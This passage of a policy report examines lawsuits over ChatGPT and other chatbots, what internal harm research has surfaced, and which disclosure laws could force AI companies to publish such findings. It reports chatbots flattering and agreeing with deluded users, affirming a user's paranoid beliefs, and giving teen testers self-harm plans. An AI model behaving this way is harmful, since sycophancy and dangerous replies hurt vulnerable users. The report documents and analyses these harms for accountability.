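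In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined twelve California cases into one coordinated proceeding. OpenAI supported the move, and the Raines, whose case was the oldest, opposed it. The judge paused all twelve cases until the court system assigned a permanent judge, and barred motions about discovery in the meantime. In August, almost a year after the Raines sued, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

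On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts on 14 October. These eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was harmful, especially to children. Texas has since filed a similar case (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

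OpenAI responded to the eight states by citing its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. It said that "no system can be perfect" and that it wanted policies for the whole AI industry, "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). All but one of the coalition's members are Republicans, and it is much smaller than the group of 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023.

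### What has actually come out of the companies' files

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, told reporters that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Associated Press's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (2026). The allegation resembles the case against the cigarette companies, but the evidence is different. In its section on what OpenAI and Altman knew, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on interviews, news reports, former employees' public statements and OpenAI's own publications. It contains no unpublished OpenAI study of harm to users.

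In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes when a user typed something unsafe. Florida quotes this warning to argue that OpenAI has known of the danger for years. That conclusion is reasonable, but the warning is poor evidence that OpenAI concealed the danger, because anyone could read it.

Florida also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to launch a day before a Google model, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. These claims, which may well be true, come from employees who spoke to the press in 2024. But the team whose work OpenAI allegedly rushed assesses catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons. More weeks of that testing might not have revealed how GPT-4o would affect lonely teenagers.

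Florida links several deaths to OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing an update that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. Adam Raine had died earlier that month, and the Florida State University gunman, who had used ChatGPT beforehand, attacked on 17 April. GPT-4o may already have been too agreeable by then, but OpenAI's admission doesn't prove it. Internal test scores from early 2025 might, which is one reason the plaintiffs need discovery.

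Some private OpenAI papers have come out in a lawsuit about money and control. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued over the company's move away from being a nonprofit. At the trial in spring 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read out diary entries from 2017 about making a profit. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, answered questions under oath about memos in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". These documents bear on whether to trust the company's assurances, but they contain nothing about how often ChatGPT harms people.

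The leaked document most closely related to harm is a set of internal rules for Meta's chatbots, more than 200 pages long, which Reuters reported on in August 2025. The rules allowed the chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, and Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples in it erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

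Meta's rules about what a chatbot may write are the nearest AI equivalent of Addison Yeaman's 1963 memo calling nicotine addictive, because both show what senior people at a company knew or accepted. Neither is a study, and the rules don't show how many children had such conversations or what happened to them afterwards. But the rules would be very useful to a plaintiff, since Meta could hardly argue that its chatbot had behaved unpredictably if it did something they allowed.

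A leak from Character.AI shows how a company can learn about its users by accident. In September 2024 the interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told staff that growth had slowed partly because of the back-to-school season. The Information, which saw the messages, pointed out that he was in effect acknowledging how much of the audience was young. It also reported that employees had worried about the effect on children. Perella's message is good evidence of users' ages, but it isn't research on harm.

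### Who sees the harm first?

Cigarette makers and Meta had evidence from research that smokers and Instagram users couldn't do themselves, such as testing tar on mice or surveying 22,410 people. A chatbot user, by contrast, has a complete transcript, and the user's family may have it too.

Several outsiders have used such transcripts to study how readily chatbots agree with users, without waiting for a leak. Allan Brooks, one of the November 2025 plaintiffs, spent weeks believing that he and ChatGPT had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of the messages he examined and flattered him in 91%. *The Washington Post* analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that the chatbot said yes about ten times as often as no. Neither result measures how often people become deluded, and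 a chatbot will say yes to many harmless requests.

Outsiders can also test the product directly. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers and reported that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning, then provided personalised plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. In October 2026 tests covered by Bonifacic, Common Sense Media found failures in a version made for teenagers. Testers can find a dangerous reply within hours of a launch, but they choose what to ask, so their results don't measure how often real children receive one.

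OpenAI is better placed than reporters to count how many users are affected. In June 2025, *The New York Times* described people whom ChatGPT had drawn into delusions. In October, OpenAI published its estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning. Reporters could not have worked out on their own that the weekly total might exceed a million people. The public doesn't know when OpenAI first made such a count.

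The prediction that companies detect harm first is about half right for AI. Outsiders can discover that a type of harm exists, but usually only the developer can tell how many people it affects.

### Selective publication

AI companies publish more about harm than Philip Morris or Meta did, but they leave out some of the most useful numbers, such as OpenAI's error rates and the share of ChatGPT's replies that were unsafe before an update. These omissions may not all be concealment, because some of the figures are uncertain and a company might not have calculated others.

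AI companies are also more open about some subjects than others. Stanford Law School's commentary lists OpenAI's research on why language models make things up and how often they do so with high confidence. OpenAI has little to lose from explaining this, because every competitor has the same problem and users run into it daily. A count of teenagers who formed a harmful attachment to ChatGPT would be more damaging and harder for outsiders to produce.

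The states' lawsuits depend partly on who reads a disclosure. Florida reproduces OpenAI advertising that tells parents ChatGPT is safe for teenagers by default, and complains that advertisements for its help with farming, cooking and health don't mention errors. OpenAI does describe errors and dangerous replies in its system cards, but a parent is far more likely to see the advertising. A company can therefore publish a risk and still leave most of the people it affects uninformed. That is a much poorer description of a cigarette maker that published nothing.

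### Has research shrunk or moved under lawyers?

There is little sign yet that lawsuits have reduced AI companies' research on users. OpenAI published its estimates of users in crisis two months after the Raines sued, and it published its first separate tests for users under 18 in August 2026, when dozens of cases were pending or in preparation. Anthropic also published its study of harmful conversations after the first wave of suits. If fear of litigation already determined what these companies released, they would probably have published less.

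But lawsuits can also encourage companies to publish mainly favorable results. A company sued for allegedly ignoring suicidal users has a good reason to announce that it has cut bad replies by 65%, and much less reason to publish how many remain. Companies could therefore publish more research while stopping the projects more likely to embarrass them.

Outsiders would find that hard to see. Jason Sattizahn said Meta's restrictions tightened in late 2021, but he didn't describe them to the Senate until 2025. If an AI company's lawyers had begun cancelling studies the week the Raines sued, the public might well not know yet. OpenAI has allegedly suppressed economic research, and staff have complained about pressure on publication, but those complaints were about jobs and politics, and nobody has traced them to lawsuits.

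Plaintiffs have used published research in ways that could discourage companies from funding more of it. In its case against OpenAI, Florida cites the MIT researchers' account of a careful four-week experiment that they ran with the company. The state reports that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it, and presents this as support for the idea that chatbots are addictive. This is the study's weakest finding because participants chose how long to talk, which the state doesn't mention.

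Failure to check users' ages may be an earlier sign of trouble than cancelled studies. Meta's critics say it avoided finding out which users were under 13 because the federal privacy law depends on what a company knows. Florida makes a similar accusation against OpenAI. It claims that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT, and that the free version had no way of checking ages when the state sued. Florida argues that OpenAI knew about these children anyway from widespread reporting. If that argument succeeds, companies would gain less by not asking users their ages. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users, and it launched ChatGPT for Teens two months after Florida sued.

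### How long does the record take to arrive?

The delays so far look much shorter for AI than for the older industries, though the documents differ a good deal in importance.

| Document or finding | Written or done | Became public | Delay | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeaman's memo on nicotine | July 1963 | May 1994 | About 31 years | Leak |
| Meta's Project Mercury | 2020 | November 2025 | About 5 years | Lawsuit |
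| Brockman's diary entries on profit | 2017 | 2026 | About 9 years | Lawsuit |
| Employees' complaints about rushed GPT-4o tests | Spring 2024 | July 2024 | About 2 months | Press interviews |
| Character.AI messages on slowing growth | September 2024 | 2025 | Less than a year | Leak |
| Testers' doubts about the sycophantic update | Spring 2025 | 2 May 2025 | Probably weeks | Company's own account |

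The delays look short partly because ChatGPT is new. OpenAI launched it in November 2022, so no finding about its users can have stayed secret for much more than four years. The table also includes only documents that have come out, so it would miss any study that OpenAI is still keeping secret. A similar table for tobacco made in 1957, four years after the companies began to work together, could not have included Yeaman's memo or the rat experiments.

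Even so, some of the improvement is probably real. Employees of AI companies move between rivals, talk to reporters and publish open letters, whereas Philip Morris kept its nicotine laboratory secret even from most of its own scientists. The nearest AI equivalent to Project Mercury is the experiment by OpenAI and MIT. Both tested whether a service affects loneliness and well-being, and OpenAI chose to publish its experiment.

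Discovery has been slower than the leaks. The plaintiffs' lawyers in California expect to question at least 20 OpenAI staff and collect terabytes of records, but the freeze in early 2026 delayed any dispute over documents that OpenAI didn't want to produce. OpenAI had already asked for a stay, which the freeze made unnecessary. Defendants often have legitimate reasons to want a stay, since answering the same questions separately in twelve cases is wasteful, but the public still has to wait longer for the records.

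Other cases may move faster. OpenAI failed to halt a separate suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Through the ten state suits, ten more courts could also order OpenAI to produce its research. In the tobacco cases, a single determined court in Minnesota forced out most of the documents.

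### Will settlements keep the files closed?

Character.AI is the first real test of this prediction, and the result matches it. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with several families, including the family of the teenager in the October 2024 suit, and didn't disclose the terms. The settlement avoided a trial that would probably have made the company's internal discussions of child safety public.

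The California plaintiffs expect much of what they collect to stay confidential at first, and their motion lists "complex protective orders" among the tasks ahead. Some secrecy is unavoidable because the evidence includes the most private conversations of people who have died or been very ill. But an order broad enough to protect those conversations can easily also cover OpenAI's research.

Attorneys general are better placed than families to insist on disclosure. The eight states suing OpenAI want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want limits on AI that improves itself, but Xinhua lists no demand that OpenAI open its files. The states could still win disclosure in a settlement, as Minnesota did when it secured lasting public access to the tobacco documents. But most of the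 country's attorneys general had the same chance with Meta a few months earlier and apparently didn't use it, so they will probably put money and product changes first again.

### How AI differs from cigarettes and social media

Chatbots offer larger benefits than Instagram, and far larger ones than cigarettes. People use them to write software, learn languages and understand medical letters. Florida has to argue that ChatGPT's harms outweigh its benefits, and OpenAI will want good evidence that they don't. Hospitals and schools will also ask for such evidence before they buy. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to keep studying users, so their research is less likely to shrink than tobacco and social media would predict. They are also more likely to publish selectively, because they will have many good results to choose from.

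AI models change faster than cigarettes did. A cigarette from 1963 was much like one from 1973, so an old study still applied to the cigarettes people were smoking. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 in April, and had moved on to GPT-6 by the autumn, while the coordinated cases still concerned GPT-4o. A jury that sees the research on GPT-4o will learn about a model several generations old, and a delay as long as Project Mercury's would be longer than ChatGPT has existed. Late disclosure is therefore more damaging for AI, even if the delays are shorter.

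Frequent updates also make it easier for a company to say that it has fixed the problem, and sometimes it will have. But old findings remain useful where the cause persists, as it may for any developer that trains its models on users' approval.

Meta could argue that other people wrote the posts that upset its users. OpenAI can't easily argue this about ChatGPT's replies, so Section 230 should be a weaker defence and more cases should reach discovery. Internal research is therefore more likely to come out through the courts, and perhaps sooner than Meta's did.

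OpenAI has other defences. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her case, arguing that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The two sides also dispute whether the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT writes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If judges decide that it does, many cases could end before OpenAI hands over any studies.

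**Disputed causation.** It is much harder to establish whether ChatGPT caused a particular suicide than whether smoking causes cancer. A transcript can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that Mathias Habib, who died at 15, had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause. This makes his family's case stronger than most, though some people who die by suicide have no known history of mental illness.

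This kind of uncertainty encourages selective publication, because a company can honestly describe an alarming result as inconclusive and not publish it. It may also encourage settlements, because a family might fail to persuade a jury, while OpenAI might face jurors who have read the transcript and don't care much about statistics.

AI companies' published system cards and studies weaken the prediction that the important facts will emerge only through leaks. Plaintiffs can also quote these documents before discovery begins, as Florida has done. If courts treat a published warning as proof of guilty knowledge and give the company no credit for publishing it, companies will probably publish less, and the AI record will start to look more like Meta's.

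Chatbot developers have a record of every conversation for as long as they store it, which may be the most important difference from tobacco. Even if a developer never studies suicide, an opponent's expert could do so using those conversations, whereas a cigarette company that never ran an experiment had no data for its opponents to find. Staying ignorant would therefore protect a chatbot developer much less than it does in the simple model of a firm that can choose not to look.

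Courts have already ordered disclosure on this scale. In a copyright case brought by news publishers, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. If severe risks of false beliefs were as common in those conversations as Anthropic found them to be in conversations with Claude, the sample would contain about 15,000 examples. That is enough for a serious study, although an expert would still struggle to find out what happened to the users afterward.

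Prosecutors have also found chat records useful. Florida opened a criminal investigation after reviewing the Florida State gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General. The obvious response for a company worried about such investigations is to store fewer conversations. Deleting them quickly would protect users' privacy, which many people would welcome, but it would also destroy the best evidence of what the chatbot did to them.

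## Which disclosure rules would bring AI companies' harm findings into the open?

US law already requires several industries to disclose unfavorable information about their products, including chemical makers since 1977 and cigarette makers since 2009. The histories of these laws are a good guide to which rules would reveal studies that an AI company would rather keep private, though none of the laws was written for chatbots. The broadest of them has led to very little disclosure because the regulator enforces it only for documents from a period of about six months.

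### Chemicals

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. In practice, companies have 30 days.

EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a page of answers to companies' questions, defines a substantial risk as one that causes considerable concern because of how serious and how likely the effect is. The company can't weigh the chemical's benefits against the risk when making this judgment. Preliminary results count, and a company shouldn't hold back an animal study because it doubts the result applies to people.

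Companies don't have to search for risks, but the agency warns that negligence or "intentional avoidance" does not excuse failing to report one. Outside laboratories have no duty to report, but the companies that hire them do. A chemical company that left reports of harm with its contractors, as Jason Sattizahn said Meta did, would probably still be breaking the law.

Companies sent in 25,222 initial notices between January 1977 and mid-December 2025, according to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. The agency now expects about 552 a year from only 35 companies, and each notice costs the company roughly $5,000. Some companies have told the agency that they responded to their own findings by changing labels, warning workers, halting production or running more studies. The extra studies suggest that reporting duties don't always discourage research,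 though companies have an obvious reason to tell their regulator about responses that reflect well on them.

Nobody knows how many findings companies should have reported and didn't. The best-known case concerns PFOA, a chemical DuPont used to make some Teflon products. EPA (2005) announced that DuPont would pay $10.25 million, then the agency's largest civil administrative penalty, and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. Seven of the eight counts fell under section 8(e), and some of the information DuPont had allegedly failed to report dated from 1981. DuPont said it had interpreted the reporting rules differently and admitted no liability.

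Over 24 years, the penalty comes to about $430,000 a year, which is very little for a company of DuPont's size. The reporting duty had been in force for more than two decades, but it took a lawsuit to bring the findings out. Robert Bilott, a lawyer who was suing DuPont on behalf of a West Virginia farmer, obtained company documents through discovery and sent them to the agency in 2001, which helped it find the violations.

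The agency had more success with a partial amnesty. Companies had complained that very high penalties discouraged them from reviewing and reporting old studies, according to EPA (1991). The agency responded with a one-time programme that capped penalties for companies that audited their own files, and by 1996 it had settled with 123 of them. A new law for AI companies would need something similar, because a company with five years of unreported studies has little reason to come forward if it faces the full penalty for each one.

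The public can usually read the notices, but the law doesn't guarantee it. EPA (2022) said it stopped posting them online in 2019 because the one employee who did the work had retired. Until it resumed posting in January 2022, people could request copies from the agency's docket centre.

### Tobacco

Congress went further in the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which added section 904 to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Cigarette makers must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "all documents" developed after 22 June 2009 that relate to the health, toxicological, behavioural or physiological effects of their products, according to U.S. Code's *Submission of health information to the Secretary* (2023). A company doesn't decide whether a finding is serious enough to report, so it can't use DuPont's defence.

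FDA's *Health Document Submission Requirements for Tobacco Products* interprets the duty to submit documents as covering research on addiction, emotion and motivation, as well as drafts that a company saves separately. Victor DeNoble's rat experiments would clearly have qualified. A similar law for social media would have covered nearly all of the Meta research described earlier in this report, including the slides from before the lawyers edited them.

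But the agency currently enforces the duty only for documents from 23 June to 31 December 2009. Companies must submit those at least 90 days before they put a product on the market, and keep all later documents in case the agency asks for them. FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) proposed to continue this policy and predicted just 32 submissions a year, from ten companies. The most likely explanation is that the agency would struggle to read every draft of every nicotine study.

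If a company fails to comply, its product is misbranded and the agency can seize it. The penalty is severe, but hardly anyone currently has to perform the duty. The public doesn't gain much either, because the law bars the agency from releasing trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The duty to preserve documents may be the most useful part. A tobacco executive who took research letters home and destroyed them, as the note attributed to Thomas Osdene describes, would now be breaking this law.

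### Clinical trials

Disclosure rules for clinical trials apply before anyone knows the results. Sponsors of many trials of drugs and medical devices must register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and report summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains. The registration and results both go on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. Sponsors who stop a trial early must still report, because the federal definition of a completion date in the eCFR includes terminated trials.

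Many sponsors don't comply. FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the rules had no results on the website. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often".

Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, attribute most gaps in clinical trial reporting to missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. They are lawyers who work on these cases, so they have seen such problems firsthand, but their clients may not be typical. They count 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and only eight formal ones since 2021. The maximum penalty was $14,724 per study per day when *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* went to press.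 At that rate, a year's delay could cost more than $5 million, but sponsors can see that the agency rarely issues a formal notice.

The 29.6% figure is embarrassing, but it exists only because sponsors have to register their trials. Nobody can calculate the equivalent for chemical companies or Meta. A list of registered studies lets a journalist or rival scientist notice a missing result and ask about it, even if the regulator doesn't.

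The disclosure rules for clinical trials would not apply to an experiment on chatbot users. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* lists observational studies and studies of behavioural interventions among those the law does not cover.

### Consumer products

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act has the shortest deadline. A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that isn't sure can usually take up to ten working days to investigate.

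The maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations is $17.15 million. In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay about $19 million to settle charges that it had reported treadmill injuries late and distributed recalled treadmills. Later that year a jury convicted two executives of failing to report dehumidifiers that could catch fire. Managers therefore have more reason to fear this law than DuPont's managers apparently had to fear the one that applied to them.

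The public sees less than it does under the chemicals law. The Commission generally can't release a company's report unless the company agrees, the case has led to a recall settlement or formal complaint, or the Commission finds that public safety requires it. Customers who hear about a recall rarely see the evidence behind it. This law is also much better suited to obvious injuries, such as a treadmill trapping a child, than to harms like a chatbot making a million people slightly lonelier. Lawyers could argue about whether it covers software at all.

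### What current AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. The largest developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

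The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack or a biological attack. A hundred suicides after a hundred separate conversations would not meet that definition. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so most people will see only an anonymised annual summary.

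New York's RAISE Act is similar and also deals with catastrophic risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's approach more closely, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

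The focus on catastrophe matches what developers already choose to write about. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026) examined technical documents from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek and found little about how the companies protected individual users.

California's SB 243 deals with ordinary users. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to remind minors to take breaks. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their procedures and stating how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The office will publish the data.

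That number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in crisis or if the software has become better at detecting them. It also leaves out how often the chatbot gave a dangerous reply, and the operator doesn't have to submit any research. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, notes that the law's many exemptions might exclude mainstream chatbots from its requirements. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support after the industry obtained changes to the bill.

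SB 243 has nonetheless become a model for other states. Sixteen states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, and most proposals included some reporting, such as annual figures on safety and adverse incidents. Two bills that Virginia's legislature sent to its Joint Commission on Technology and Science for study would have gone further. The first would have required companies to publish their safety test findings and an anonymised catalogue of incidents. The second would have given them 15 days to tell the attorney general about any known death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency linked to a chatbot. The first bill comes closest to a duty to publish harm research, although a company could still argue that a study of its users isn't a safety test.

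The European Union's AI Act falls between SB 53 and SB 243. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess "systemic" risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A single death, or serious harm to one person's health, can count as a serious incident if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly.

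A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. It gives them ten days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to health, and it treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk alongside weapons, hacking and loss of control. A company that took the manipulation risk seriously would have to study some of the harms that Anthropic's researchers found in conversations with Claude. But the detailed findings go to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. Meta refused to sign the code. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the duties covered by the code were already in force.

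Federal law could still override the U.S. state rules. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order discouraging states from passing burdensome AI laws, with an exemption for child safety. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but Congress could. When JCOTS reported in August 2026, Congress had not enacted any chatbot law. The SAFE BOTs Act, one of the bills then before Congress, would stop states from legislating on the matters it covers. It would require break reminders and fund a four-year government study of chatbots and minors' mental health, but the commission's summary lists no duty on companies to disclose their own research. Passing the bill in that form could eliminate some state reporting rules.

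### A stopped study under each rule

Suppose a chatbot developer plans an experiment in which half the participants stop using its product for a month. In a one-week pilot, the people who stop say they feel less lonely and depressed. The company decides that they felt better only because they expected to, and cancels the rest of the experiment, as Meta did with Project Mercury. The table assumes that Congress has extended the four older laws to chatbots and changed nothing else.

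| Rule | Who would receive the results | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, section 8(e) | The regulator within 30 days, if the risk counted as substantial | The notice, if the regulator posted it |
| Tobacco, section 904 | Nobody yet, but the company would have to keep the documents | Nothing |
| Clinical trials | A public registry within a year, unless the pilot counted as a feasibility study | The plan, the early end and summary results |
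| Consumer products, section 15(b) | Probably nobody, because nobody was seriously injured | Nothing |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nobody | Nothing |
| SB 243 | Nobody | An unrelated count of crisis referrals |
| EU AI Act and code | Perhaps the AI Office, if the company treated the effect as a systemic risk | At most a summary |

The clinical trial rules do best, but their exemption for feasibility studies would be a serious weakness in rules for AI companies. A company could call the first stage of every experiment a feasibility study and stop there if it disliked the result. A version for AI would have to cover feasibility studies too.

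Section 8(e) might require the company to disclose some results but not others. A slight improvement in mood over a week is probably not a "risk of considerable concern", and the company would say that participants' expectations explained it. A fall in suicidal thoughts among the people who quit would be much harder to withhold, even if the pilot was small.

### Registering studies before the results

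The best starting point for an AI law is therefore a public register of studies. Before enrolling anyone in a study, a company would record what it planned to measure, how, and in how many people. It would post the results within a year of the last measurement, whether they were good, bad or inconclusive, and explain why it had stopped any study early. If Mercury had been on such a register, researchers would have known by 2021 that Meta had run a pilot and was required to publish the results.

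Registering studies in advance works well for surveys and experiments, which take weeks to organise. It works less well for log analysis, because an employee can search a million stored conversations in an afternoon and register the study only if the result is reassuring. A better rule for logs would require companies to publish a fixed set of figures every year, such as the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning, the share of replies to them that break the company's own rules, and the error rates of the software that does the counting. OpenAI has already published the first of these figures voluntarily, which suggests the requirement is reasonable.

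The register would also need limits. Developers constantly test small changes on some of their users, and outsiders don't need to know about a test of button colours. A reasonable rule would cover any study that measures users' health, mood, relationships, dependence on the product or exposure to dangerous replies. Companies would try to avoid the rule by measuring only time spent or subscriptions. The rule couldn't prevent this, but an auditor could look for it.

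A company could also respond by running fewer studies, as the economic model of mandatory disclosure predicts. The compulsory annual figures would help because the company would still have to collect some evidence of harm. Without any required measurement, the public might get a complete register that contains very little research.

### What counts as an adverse finding?

The EPA can use fairly precise thresholds for poisons, but nobody has an equivalent scale for loneliness or emotional dependence. If a chemical kills half the test animals at a swallowed dose below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the company should report it regardless of how many people are exposed. Between 50 and 500 milligrams, whether the company should report it depends partly on exposure. Above 500, the result isn't reportable.

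If the law required companies to disclose every statistically significant result, honest companies that measured many outcomes would file a lot of meaningless reports. A company that tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if its product has no effect on anyone.

The rule would also reward companies for running studies too small to detect harm. A simple experiment needs roughly 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, the size found in the 2025 Facebook deactivation experiment. With 500 in each group, it would miss the effect about five times out of six, and the company could truthfully report that it had found no significant harm.

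Publishing every registered result avoids both problems because the company doesn't have to classify the results. Readers can see the sample size and decide whether "no significant harm" means much. A separate rule for emergencies is still worth having. It would list a few events, such as deaths, suicide attempts and psychiatric emergencies, and require companies to report them within about 15 days, as in the Virginia bill. For findings that fit neither rule, lawmakers could borrow the standard in section 8(e), but they should expect arguments like DuPont's.

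### Should lawyers be able to use reported findings in court?

Companies will say they can't publish harm research if every study is used against them in court. Some precedents support giving them protection. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't use the reports to punish pilots, except for accidents and crimes, and it usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

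Anonymity wouldn't work for chatbot companies, because a report about a company with 900 million weekly users would identify OpenAI even without its name. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to care about safety, because their own lives are at risk.

The rules for crash investigations are a closer match. In lawsuits for damages, federal law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, which contain its conclusions about the cause. Lawyers can generally use the investigators' factual reports. Families can therefore prove what happened, but they have to make their own case about who was to blame.

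Some companies have asked for much more, under what lawyers call the self-critical analysis privilege. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court refused to let the plaintiff see the minutes of hospital staff meetings that reviewed a patient's treatment, because doctors needed to be able to criticise one another frankly. Later courts have mostly rejected or narrowed the privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect routine safety reviews done before an accident, because it thought companies had plenty of other reasons to carry them out, including avoiding lawsuits.

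The judges in *Dowling* may have been too optimistic, given what Meta's lawyers allegedly told its researchers. But a full privilege would have kept the best evidence from the juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles, encouraging candour at the company by weakening injured users' cases. A narrower protection seems better. If a company registered a study, published it on time and acted on what it found, plaintiffs could use the study to seek compensation but not punitive damages. The benefit would be substantial, since punitive damages made up half of K.G.M.'s award in Los Angeles. A company that hid a study would get no protection.

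This protection wouldn't remove every reason to avoid research, because a company would still owe compensation to people its product had already hurt. That seems fair. The law would also have to define "acted on", or a company could publish an alarming result, add a pop-up reminder and claim the protection.

### Free speech and trade secrets

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require businesses to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in their advertising if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts disagree about how far this rule applies beyond advertising.

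Two 2024 decisions by a federal appeals court could make it harder to write an AI disclosure law in California. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that online companies write reports on how their services might harm children, because it forced them to give opinions on a contested subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that the state probably couldn't make social media companies explain how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

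A law that requires companies to disclose existing results and simple counts should be safer in court than one that requires them to assess whether a chatbot is dangerous. "Of the 981 people who finished the study, those who used the chatbot most were lonelier" is a factual statement, even if people disagree about what it means. The government could also let companies publish their own interpretation beside each result. Meta, for example, could have used this to explain its theory about expectations. Companies would probably sue anyway, and the outcome would be uncertain.

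Whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech is disputed, and JCOTS raises the question of whether users have a right to receive them. Both questions matter more for laws that restrict what chatbots can write than for reporting rules, which don't restrict the conversations.

The trade-secret objection is stronger for some documents than others. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), cigarette makers defeated a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish each brand's ingredients, because a federal appeals court held that this would take their trade secrets without compensation. An AI developer could make a similar argument about its training methods. It would have a much weaker case for hiding the share of distressed users who received a dangerous reply, because a competitor couldn't use that number to build a chatbot.

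The chemicals law already lets companies protect details of how they make a chemical, but it generally doesn't let them keep health and safety studies of it confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker could lose a property right if the government published its safety data after promising to keep it secret, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing that it might be published. An AI law should therefore state from the start which results will become public.

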